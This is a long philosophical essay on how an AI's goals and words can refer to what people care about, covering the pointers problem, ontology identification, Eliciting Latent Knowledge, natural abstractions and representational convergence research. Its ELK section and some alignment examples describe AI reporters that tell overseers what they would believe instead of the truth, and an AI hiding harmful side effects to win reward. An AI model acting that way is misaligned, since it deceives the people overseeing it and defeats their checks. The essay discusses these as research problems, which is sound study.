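So the AI should aim at the things Bob cares about, not at his estimates of them. But he might want ghosts to be happy. If the AI uses Bob's model of the world, it will make his mistakes, but a better model may not contain anything that his wish could be about. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem: which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what does "correspond" mean? This is very close to the question of what Bob's words refer to, but it is about the parts of his model rather than his words.

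In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, one reader thought ghosts were less of a problem. Bob can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and keep wanting that after he stops believing in them. Another reader offered a harder case, someone who justifies nearly all her values by saying that they please her ancestors, who she thinks are still around. If she learned that they weren't, she might give up those values, keep them for other reasons, or decide that "pleasing the ancestors" was never meant literally. Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, thinks nobody should impose a general solution from outside. He wants the AI to learn which ways of dealing with such discoveries people would endorse.

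Even an AI that represents only particles and fields can find a pattern in them where Bob finds water, which makes water unlike ghosts. Wentworth makes this point about trees. Trees recur in many places, and examining one tells you about others, so an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern too. We need experiments to find out whether different systems really do form the same concepts. But H2O and watery stuff are both patterns of this kind, and an AI could recognise both without knowing which corresponds to Bob's variable.

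### Diamonds and nuclear physics

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, published an article called *Ontology identification problem* about how to tie a goal to a model of the world that may change. An ontology here is the set of objects and properties that a person or machine uses to represent the world.

Suppose some designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they want a system to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the system's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the designers tell the system to maximise the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects.

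Then the system gets experimental results that take nuclear physics to explain. A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. If the system can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, the simplest one that fits its data contains an enormous computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the system's camera. The system would try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do.

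If Putnam is right, the designers' word "carbon" already referred to atoms with six protons, just as "water" already referred to H2O in 1750. The word would keep its reference after the discovery, but the goal they wrote down would fail because they tied it to a description that nothing real fits. The system is like an eighteenth-century speaker whose word "water" could refer only to an element, and so referred to nothing. An externalist can tell the designers what their goal should have been about, but they would still have to write it in a form that the system could apply to physics nobody has discovered yet.

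They could tell the system to ask them whenever it was unsure. But then it would need a way to find them, and Arbital points out that the same problem comes back if their description of themselves also mentions indivisible atoms.

Rebinding also involves choices that the original goal doesn't settle. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the system has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts as diamond. This is like asking in 1933 whether heavy water was water. Arbital compares it with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who starts to think of human minds as made of parts will notice that chimpanzees have some of those parts, and whether she then counts chimpanzees as people depends on what she values.

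Perhaps Bob's concepts need not depend on any one theory. In a dialogue on LessWrong, Daniel, who works on ontology identification, suggests that his concept of a chair should contain only what many different theories of chairs have in common. He could then make the same predictions about chairs whether they turned out to consist of atoms or of quantum fields. His partner wasn't sure that the old concept survives a change of theory, since someone who learns modern physics may replace her whole ontology and keep the old one as a simple approximation for moving furniture. Daniel's suggestion has a drawback for "water". A concept that contained nothing about composition would still apply to water whatever chemists discovered, but it would also apply to XYZ unless it included a clause such as "the same stuff as these samples".

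### What is so and what Bob would think

Even if the AI's model contains what Bob cares about, the AI has to report it to him in terms he understands. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that runs a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the calculations behind that prediction to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label.

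Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the AI's model into the person's. The AI might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the value that matches them. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

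Suppose that Bob labels the training cases, the first three rows below:

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What Bob concludes | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief walks out with it on camera | no | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens | no | no | no | no |
| After training: a thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | no | yes | no | yes |

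Both reporters get every training case right, so the data give no reason to prefer the one that will answer correctly in the last row. Adding that row to the training data wouldn't help, because Bob would mistakenly label it "yes", and his mistakes favour the simulator, which copies them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about training a language model on only correct answers, which fit both "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what he thinks is the truth".

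The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes one proposal that uses pairs of worlds. The two worlds look identical on camera, but in one of them somebody has stolen the diamond. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This would certainly count against a pure simulator. But the two worlds also differ in other ways, such as whether someone has tampered with a cable, and a reporter that responded to the cable would earn the reward too.

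If the AI learns "water" from Bob's own labels, and Bob mistakenly labeled a glass of gin "water", a simulator will call the gin water too, but a translator won't. For a river of XYZ, there are two possible translations. The river is water if Bob's word refers to watery stuff, but not if it refers to H2O. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions that aren't philosophically difficult, such as whether a diamond has left the building, and nobody disputes what that means.

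### Would automatic identification prove too much?

There is an argument that no algorithm could reliably find the translator from a limited set of examples. Suppose an algorithm takes a predictor and a finite set of easy cases that people have labelled correctly, and produces a reporter.

1. It is safe: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
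2. It generalises: the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
3. We can add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor, and run the algorithm again. Because every reporter is safe, we can trust a "yes" from any of them.
4. If we can always find a suitable predictor for the next round, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.
5. Some of those cases are so unfamiliar that people would have to adjust their concepts to describe them, and how they adjust them depends on what they want the concepts for.
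6. So the final reporter would reflect people's values, although the examples contained only factual questions with factual answers.

It is hard to see where the information about values came from. The argument's defenders suspect that no such algorithm exists, though they concede that they haven't found a formal contradiction. They illustrate step 5 with a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. An experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified her in several ways, and they chose the one that suited their purposes.

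Critics have attacked most of the assumptions. One pointed out that a process can improve forever without covering everything. For example, a reporter that judges whether short essays are about astrology could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would always cover new cases but never reach a long essay. Another critic thought that step 4 assumed too much, because a suitable predictor might not exist for every larger set of cases, and without one the process stops.

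The demand for perfect safety is also unrealistic. If each round has a 99.9 per cent chance of adding no false label, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is only about 37 per cent. Repeating the process also can't extract more information than the original examples and the learner's assumptions contained. The defenders answer that the rounds might just be steps in one long calculation that extracts this information.

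A more practical objection is that the reporter could answer "unclear" when a case gets too strange. The defenders reply that knowing when to answer "unclear" also requires knowing people's values. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use the molecules in ordinary food. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would do no harm. A system that had learned to ignore changes of position and orientation would also have to learn that mirroring matters for dogs.

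The argument shows that the examples alone can't guarantee safety, which is true of learning in general, as we saw with quus. I don't think it shows that automatic identification is impossible. An algorithm could start with strong expectations, as children do when they learn words, and those expectations might include information about what people value. But then somebody has to check that the expectations are right for the dog.

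### Contents no human word expresses

So far the AI has been able to describe what Bob cares about, even if only as an intricate pattern of particles. But Bob may not be able to describe what the AI picks out. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease. It might also fit no human category, so that people wouldn't even know what sort of thing to look for.

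In that case people would at least know that the AI was classifying things, and might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever imagine a stranger case, in which an AI that draws maps keeps redesigning its methods until its maps no longer pick out objects and describe them in any way that people recognise. A system that produces English sentences could be just as strange. If the outputs of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, mean anything, they might express constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

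Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping. People could look for a human content that overlaps with the AI's or plays a similar role, or they could adopt the AI's word. If the AI reports that Bob's river is "gloobish", Bob could define the word as "having whatever feature makes the AI's red light flash", but then he would learn only that the light was flashing. He would do better to use "gloobish" as Putnam used "elm", to refer to the feature itself by deferring to those who can recognise it. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way, since it may not know anything. A similar problem arises when people give an AI instructions. Nobody can simply tell it not to harm people if it has no concept of harm, but it might have another concept that depends on facts about human flourishing and could serve the same purpose.

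The facts that determine an AI's contents might be alien too. Cappelen and Dever observe that the classic arguments for externalism start from facts about how people happen to use words, such as their willingness to let doctors correct them about "arthritis". The words of creatures who never deferred to anyone might work differently. They suggest that what "snow is white" means for GPT-3 might depend partly on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text.

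They admit that not just anything can fix a meaning. If Alex claims that the arrangement of quartz crystals in his pet rock makes it say that it's snowing, he has to explain how crystals could make a rock say anything. The suggestion about Common Crawl seems to need a similar explanation, and they don't give one.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund agrees that different creatures' words could get their meanings in different ways. But he says externalism might still be a necessary truth, if no creature could have thoughts without the right relations to its surroundings. He also thinks Swampman is a better reason than AI to want a more general theory of what fixes meaning. Swampman seems to have thoughts because he is so like us, whereas a sceptic can say that treating an AI as if it had thoughts is merely convenient.

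On alien contents, Eklund separates three cases that Cappelen and Dever run together:

- The AI may have strange predicates, like Goodman's "grue". He doesn't count these as alien, because they are still predicates, however hard people find them to learn.
- Its sentences may contain no names or predicates, only expressions of some unfamiliar kind.
- It may have no sentences with truth conditions at all.

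A language can seem to differ in structure from ours more than it does. In some language "Socrates Plato" might be a complete sentence, which looks odd until we learn that putting two names together just means that they name the same person. Eklund also asks what would make a strange system of marks a language at all, but he believes that alien languages are possible because he has found no good argument against them. He speculates that an AI, unlike Swampman, may have a mind with a different structure from ours, if it has one, and that a language it developed by itself might not share the structure of human languages. But an AI could also, he adds, learn English with exactly the structure it has.

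Even if none of this happened, Bob could have trouble with an AI whose predicates cut across "water". Such an AI would be alien only in the sense that Eklund sets aside, but a goal written in its predicates could still leave out Bob's water.

### Can the AI just read Bob's sentences?

Bob can tell the AI, in English, that he wants clean water. A reader called Richard argued in the comments on *The Pointers Problem* that a very capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, including what they would want the words to refer to if they were better informed. If so, Bob's sentences already pick out the right variables.

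Wentworth answered that an AI can know what someone means and still not do it. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often a man presses a button, and he promises to press it if the AI designs him a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. Richard replied that this is a different problem. You could talk to an alien about happiness until you both had the same thing in mind, and it might still not care whether anyone was happy. Wentworth held that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the AI, its designers can't train it to act on them without some way to pick them out.

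I think Richard is right to separate what Bob's "water" refers to from whether the AI will fetch him any. But Richard's reply depends on what "understanding Bob" means, and another commenter distinguished two senses. In the first, the AI matches Bob's concepts with its own so that they apply to the same things. In the second, it is very good at predicting what Bob will say and do when someone uses his words. The human simulator understands Bob perfectly in the second sense.

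*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains why training on text might produce only the second sort of understanding. People have a way of judging whether something is a tree, but a good enough fake will fool them. A model that predicts what people write needs to represent that fallible way of judging. Representing what people would conclude after studying biology for as long as they liked is less useful for prediction. Asking the model in English for real trees doesn't solve the problem, since something still has to connect the phrase "real trees" to trees. A commenter expected this to change once models are trained with feedback on real-world tasks. The reply was that someone who asks for a tree to be cut down and rewards what looks right can still be fooled, for example by a papier-mâché copy.

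The post allows that the connection might be easy to make if the AI's own picture of the world also contains trees, or something close to them. Then the AI would have a use for the category apart from predicting people. That is more plausible for water than for ghosts, since an AI that runs a reservoir has to predict what the liquid will do. Its designers could test whether it has learned what water is or only what Bob would call water by using a case where the two differ, such as a sealed tank of clear liquid that Bob would take for water and a chemist wouldn't. If the AI treats the tank as Bob would, they have tied its goal to his opinion. They can run this test only where a chemist knows the answer.

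## Do machines form the same concepts as people?

The designers of an AI that runs a reservoir have a much easier job if studying reservoirs would lead any capable system to roughly Bob's concept of water. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners studying the same world usually settle on much the same summaries of it. The idea resembles Lewis's naturalness, but Lewis ranked properties by their definitions in fundamental physics, while Wentworth looks for summaries that help anyone predict one part of the world from another.

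### The temperature of a glass of water

Suppose a glass of water has stood on Bob's table all morning. It contains about eight million billion billion molecules. A full description of the left half would give the position and speed of every molecule in it, but nearly all of this information is useless for predicting the right half, because collisions soon scramble it. The temperature is an exception, because if the left half is at 20 °C, the right half is too.

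Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given the variable. Once Bob knows the temperature, further details about the left half tell him nothing more about the right half.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine the variable. Bob can put his thermometer in either half.

Their own example is a gas in a closed container. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, since molecules on either side of the dividing line still push on each other. It is also easy to find variables that meet one condition and fail the other:

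| Variable | Are the halves independent, given it? | Does either half reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| temperature | yes | yes |
| whether the water is above 10 °C | no: if the left half is at 30 °C and not 20 °C, the right half is warmer too | yes |
| temperature, plus the position of one molecule in the left half | yes | no: the right half doesn't reveal where that molecule is |

The second variable leaves out something the halves share, and the third includes something they don't.

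### When a concept carries over

Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents carry over from one ontology to another. Applied to Bob and the AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Bob and the AI divide what they observe into the same two parts, and make the same predictions about them.
2. Each of them has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
3. Bob's variable is also one that either part reveals by itself.
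4. So the value of Bob's variable is information that both parts carry, and the AI's variable accounts for all such information.
5. Anyone who knew the value of the AI's variable could therefore work out the value of Bob's.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. The AI might use a complete description of the left half as its variable, because that trivially accounts for everything the halves share. Bob's variable can be a function of that description only if it can be worked out from the left half alone. The AI could equally have used the right half, so Bob's variable must also be recoverable from that half alone.

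The AI's variable may contain a lot of information that Bob's doesn't, for example if it is a full list of molecules. But if both variables are natural, each determines the other.

The result also holds when there are small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always agree. On average, someone who has seen the second batch is missing only 0.058 bits of information about the first result, where one bit is the outcome of a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is missing, on average, at most about 0.12 bits about the first result.

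The first assumption is the most demanding. Bob and the AI may disagree about other things, but they must agree about the two parts in question. Someone who believes in ghosts expects noises in the attic that the AI doesn't expect, so the theorem can't help with the ghost version of the pointers problem. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of parts. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the speakers to discover which words go with which latents.

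Another limit of the theorem is that the AI could have a guaranteed translation of Bob's concept of water and still not know whether the concept covers XYZ. Two buckets from the same lake would each reveal whether the lake contains H2O and whether it contains watery stuff. If Bob and the AI are certain that H2O and watery stuff always go together, each variable determines the other, and the two are interchangeable under the theorem.

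### Pictures and captions

The best-known evidence on whether real networks share concepts comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things, with pictures and sentences as two kinds of shadow.

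A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to inputs it treats as similar. Two networks' embeddings can't be compared number by number, but researchers can compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to networks trained on images, and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture they found the ten pictures with the closest embeddings, and for its caption the ten closest captions. They scored how similar an image network and a language model were by the share of those ten pictures whose captions were among the ten captions.

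Better language models agreed more with the vision networks. But the highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect 1 reflects noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, large networks are more likely than small ones to find the best of them, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world where each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence. These learners represent how often things occur together, and the frequencies are the same whether the learner counts pictures or sentences. They acknowledge that real captions leave things out. Words may not convey what it is like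 to watch a total eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### How fine is the agreement?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can raise networks' similarity scores. On many measures, networks with longer embeddings look more alike even when they are unrelated. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recorded the scores for the mismatched data, and counted only the amount by which the real scores exceeded them.

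They applied the correction to 204 pairs of networks. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that counts neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how near.

Even this agreement may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that among 1,024 pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. A vision network might match a photograph of a car with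 cars in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with captions about the same make.

When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The networks share broad categories but arrange the members within them differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference, because longer captions stopped improving agreement once they reached 100 to 250 words.

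Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend no longer held for recent language models when ability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation persisted when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. The best agreement scores exceeded 0.3, higher than those of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Two networks of the same kind scored about 0.5.

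Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 pairs, so their findings don't rule out poor agreement on fine distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the rival hypotheses rest on measures of different strength, applied in different settings. It proposes describing what two networks share by listing the tests of agreement they pass, which seems more useful than asking whether they have "converged". For example, a vision network and a language model could pass a test for grouping lakes with rivers but fail one for ranking lakes by similarity.

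### Translation without a dictionary

Networks trained on the same kind of data agree much better. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated between the embeddings of different text networks without telling the translator which embeddings came from the same text. They gave it embeddings of a million passages from one network and embeddings of a different million passages from another.

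The translator had to produce embeddings that a second program couldn't distinguish from the target network's own. It also had to preserve the distances between passages and recover roughly the original embedding when it translated back. These constraints wouldn't have been enough if each network had arranged its passages in its own way.

Jha and colleagues then tested whether the translation of a passage was closer to the target network's embedding of that passage than to its embeddings of 8,191 other passages. This was true 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of networks.

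The passages came from questions and Wikipedia answers. The translator did much worse on medical records, and for one pair of networks it found the right record only 1 per cent of the time. As with the pictures, the broad layout carried over better than the details. The translations were still close to the right embeddings, with an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical in direction, but medical records probably resemble each other so closely that a roughly right translation fits hundreds of them.

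### Machines and people

Nobody can read Bob's embeddings, so researchers compare machines with people through their judgments. In one common test, people see photographs of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the reasoning behind the test. Someone may pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but pair the milk with wine when wine replaces the table. Many such choices together show how people group things. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) compares models' choices with 4.7 million of these judgments, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. A model pairs the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and gets a point if a person chose the remaining picture as the odd one out.

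Another method is to compare how people and models rate words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) did this for 4,442 words, using two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models agreed closely with people on qualities such as emotion, but less well on how much people experience a thing through their senses or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. These models are now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 study with the same pattern. It also reports its own experiments, in which 21 more recent models listed the properties of abstract concepts and consistently drew on different kinds of properties than people did.

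Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see comparisons between models and people as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses. But text may contain more sensory information than models usually show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that further training on some human ratings substantially improves a model's own ratings.

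Even if the gap is permanent, it is a stronger reason to doubt that a model shares Bob's concept of water than to doubt that it can refer to the same substance. A model might misjudge how much of Bob's idea of water comes from the feel of a bath and still sort liquids exactly as he does. Putnam knew very little about elms, but on his account of reference he could still refer to them.

### The same map of two planets

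All these measurements compare how two systems arrange things, not what the arrangements are about. Suppose engineers train one network on Earth's pictures and texts and another on Twin Earth's, all from before chemists on either planet found any difference between H2O and XYZ. The pictures look the same and the texts match word for word, so every neighbour in one network has a counterpart in the other, and the score is a perfect 1. A translator like that of Jha and colleagues, which doesn't need the same text embedded by both networks, would turn the first network's embedding of "water" into the second's, even though the first network learned from pictures of H2O and the second from pictures of XYZ.

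*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection using the disjunction problem, which arose when Bob mistook vodka for water. Measures based on correlation can't show whether a network's state represents only water, or either water or something else correlated with it. The paper suggests studying what networks use their representations for, as some philosophers do with animals. This might solve the vodka case, since a network that has to predict whether a liquid will burn must distinguish vodka from water. But it wouldn't distinguish between the networks on the two planets, because their tasks are also the same.

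The Platonic hypothesis can be read as a claim about reality, not just about agreement between networks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure, but finds this further claim unclear. Huh and colleagues identify reality with a probability distribution over events, but a distribution isn't a representation, so representations couldn't come to resemble it. They may mean only that networks converge on a representation *of* that distribution. But if XYZ falls as rain on Twin Earth exactly as often as H2O does on Earth, and fills the same proportion of baths, the two planets' distributions have the same form.

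A poor match doesn't show that two systems are referring to different things, either. The London laundress of 1750 would have grouped water with soap and starch, and a modern chemist might group it with ammonia and hydrogen sulphide. If Putnam is right, both use "water" to refer to H2O.

A good match is still useful to the AI's designers, because a system that groups liquids as Bob does probably won't give him vodka when he asks for water. To find out which liquid its concept is about, they would also need to know where its data came from.

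### Who chooses the scale?

Even temperature is a good summary only at certain scales of size and time. Someone who knew the speeds of a billion molecules in Bob's glass could estimate its temperature to within a hundredth of a degree. With only 100 molecules, the estimate would typically be off by about 24 degrees, so a part that small is a poor guide to the temperature of the rest. And for a few seconds after Bob pours hot water down one side of the glass, the halves have different temperatures. The behavior of the molecules doesn't determine how large a part to consider or how long to wait, so someone has to choose, and a creature the size of a molecule might choose differently.

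A person's purpose also affects which details are worth keeping. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of a person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground, and remembers a big scary dog near kids. The paper treats such summaries as a trade-off between brevity and meaning. This summary may be enough for a parent, but a dog breeder would want to remember that the dog was a Labrador.

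Current networks also share people's scale and purposes through their training data, because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. The networks may agree because they learned from the same human habits, not because there is only one good way to sort things in nature. A network trained only on protein folding might form concepts that Bob has no use for.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trace the agreement to the relationship between objects and their attributes, which networks have to learn whatever data they are trained on. They also find that language models agree more about common words than rare ones, which they attribute to having too little data on the rare words. This finding fits either explanation, since networks have learned common words best and people also use them most.

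I think the argument from scale weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis without refuting it. Once Bob has chosen to compare the two halves of a glass of water that has stood all morning, he can't choose what temperature he finds, and an alien who made the same comparison would get the same answer. So a weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, in which learners find much the same summaries if they share a scale and a purpose. That may be enough for an AI trained on human data, though its designers would have to check again if it began to learn mainly from its own instruments.

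For "water", the learner's purpose is a bigger problem than scale. A learner that has to predict which gases an electric current will release from a liquid needs to know the liquid's composition. A learner that only has to predict whether Bob's guests will still be thirsty after drinking it could group XYZ with H2O and never make a mistake.

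## Do a language model's words refer?

A language model can write "water boils at 100 °C" as easily as Bob can. The model has written something true if its word "water" refers to water, but if the word refers to nothing, the model has only produced marks that readers take for a true sentence. A good match between how the model and Bob sort liquids doesn't settle whether the model's word refers to water.

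### The ant and the octopus

Putnam raised the question in 1981 by imagining an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and wasn't trying to draw him, so Putnam denied that the trail depicts him, although a passerby may see his face in it.

Putnam then imagined a computer without any senses that talks about apples well enough to pass for a person. He thought its words referred to apples no more than the ant's trail depicted Churchill. The programmers had seen apples, but he considered this link too weak, because the machine would go on talking in the same way if every apple disappeared. This reasoning may also rule out cases where people do refer. Bob refers to a distant star, even though he would go on talking about it for years after it had burnt out. Unlike the machine, though, Bob can perceive many of the other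 things he talks about.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of them in the other's place. It can make small talk, but it has never been on land, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't connect the word "coconut" to anything and doesn't know what the word means. When the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

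The bear example is weak evidence. A present-day language model would probably give sensible advice, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Even if the octopus had given good advice, Bender and Koller could still say that it didn't know what a bear was. They asked whether a system could learn what words mean from text alone, which is a different question from whether its words refer. Putnam, for example, couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

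### Luke and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use this difference to defend the models. In their version of Putnam's story, ants at a picnic form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The only thing Luke has ever read about Peano is a one-sentence article that wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything.

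Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because they fit Gödel better than Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of his word, which reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. A model trained on the same article would have got the word from the same source. Critics say that a model receives only strings of symbols, whose shapes don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about the shapes, but point out that people wrote those strings to talk about Peano, apples or water, and the strings have that history whether or not the model can detect it.

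They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano. His case is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things he has never perceived. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could also refer.

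After Luke and Izzy, someone who thinks that a model's words don't refer needs a longer argument than the one about the octopus:

1. A word refers to something only if its user has had dealings with that thing, or has borrowed the word from people who refer to it.
2. To borrow a word's reference, one must intend to use it as those people do.
3. A language model has had no dealings with the things its words are supposed to refer to.
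4. A language model has no intentions.
5. So a language model's words don't refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention in the second step is at most an implicit intention to go along with one's community, of the sort a small child has. It can't be an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, or Luke would have referred to Gödel. They leave open whether language models have this intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

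### Is a history enough?

Ostertag argues that a word's history explains less than this defence requires. An explanation of why one thing happened *and not another* has to mention some difference between them. If only John had untreated syphilis, that helps explain why he developed paresis, a late effect of the disease, and his friends didn't. Similarly, history explains why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, because there was no XYZ in the word's past. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen, since wherever people encountered H2O they also encountered oxygen.

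Ostertag considers whether chemists could make the difference, because they never use "water" for pure oxygen. But chemists don't use it only for pure H2O either. A chemist who wants a warm water bath for a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but may mean something stricter by "water" in an isotope-sensitive experiment. Other people might defer only to chemists' strictest scientific uses, but then we would have to explain how their deference picks out just those uses, which is hard to do without mentioning beliefs or intentions.

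This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference, but it is a version of the qua problem and affects Bob's word as much as the model's. English speakers must have solved the problem, perhaps by thinking of their samples as samples of a liquid. A model might then need only to borrow the reference they fixed. Ostertag accepts that its words could then refer in principle, if models can have the right intentions or if borrowing doesn't require any, but he doubts that either condition holds.

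### Can training replace an intention?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. He rejects Kripke's requirement that a speaker must intend to preserve a name's reference, and asks what purpose that intention serves.

Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names without thinking, so later uses don't each require a new intention, as long as the speaker hasn't decided to use the name differently. But when someone first learns a name, something has to connect their future use of it to the way others have used it. An intention makes this connection in people, and he argues that training makes it in a language model, by adjusting the model until it uses words as they are used in the texts it learned from.

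His argument also covers "water", "gold", "money" and many other general words. Whoever introduced such a word had to be near some samples, but people who pick it up later don't have to be.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, objects that training uses texts only to estimate which words are likely to follow which, and doesn't treat them as being about anything. Similarly, someone could count how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books without caring what Kant was saying. The essay supports this objection by asking ChatGPT how it works. That is weak evidence, since a model's description of itself mostly repeats what people have published about such systems, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

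Suppose a program writes sentences by looking up how often each word follows the one before it in Kant's works. It got all its words from Kant, and its designer built it to continue Kant's habits, but few people would say that it refers to God when it prints "God". Koch therefore has to say how much of a word's use a machine must preserve for its words to refer. A language model preserves far more than this program does. It can keep track of Peano through a paraphrase, a translation and a question about his axioms. That makes Koch's view more plausible for language models, but it also suggests that training preserves reference only if the model has learned more than which word comes next.

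### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend both of the steps about intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In their first example, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, apparently because she meant the animal.

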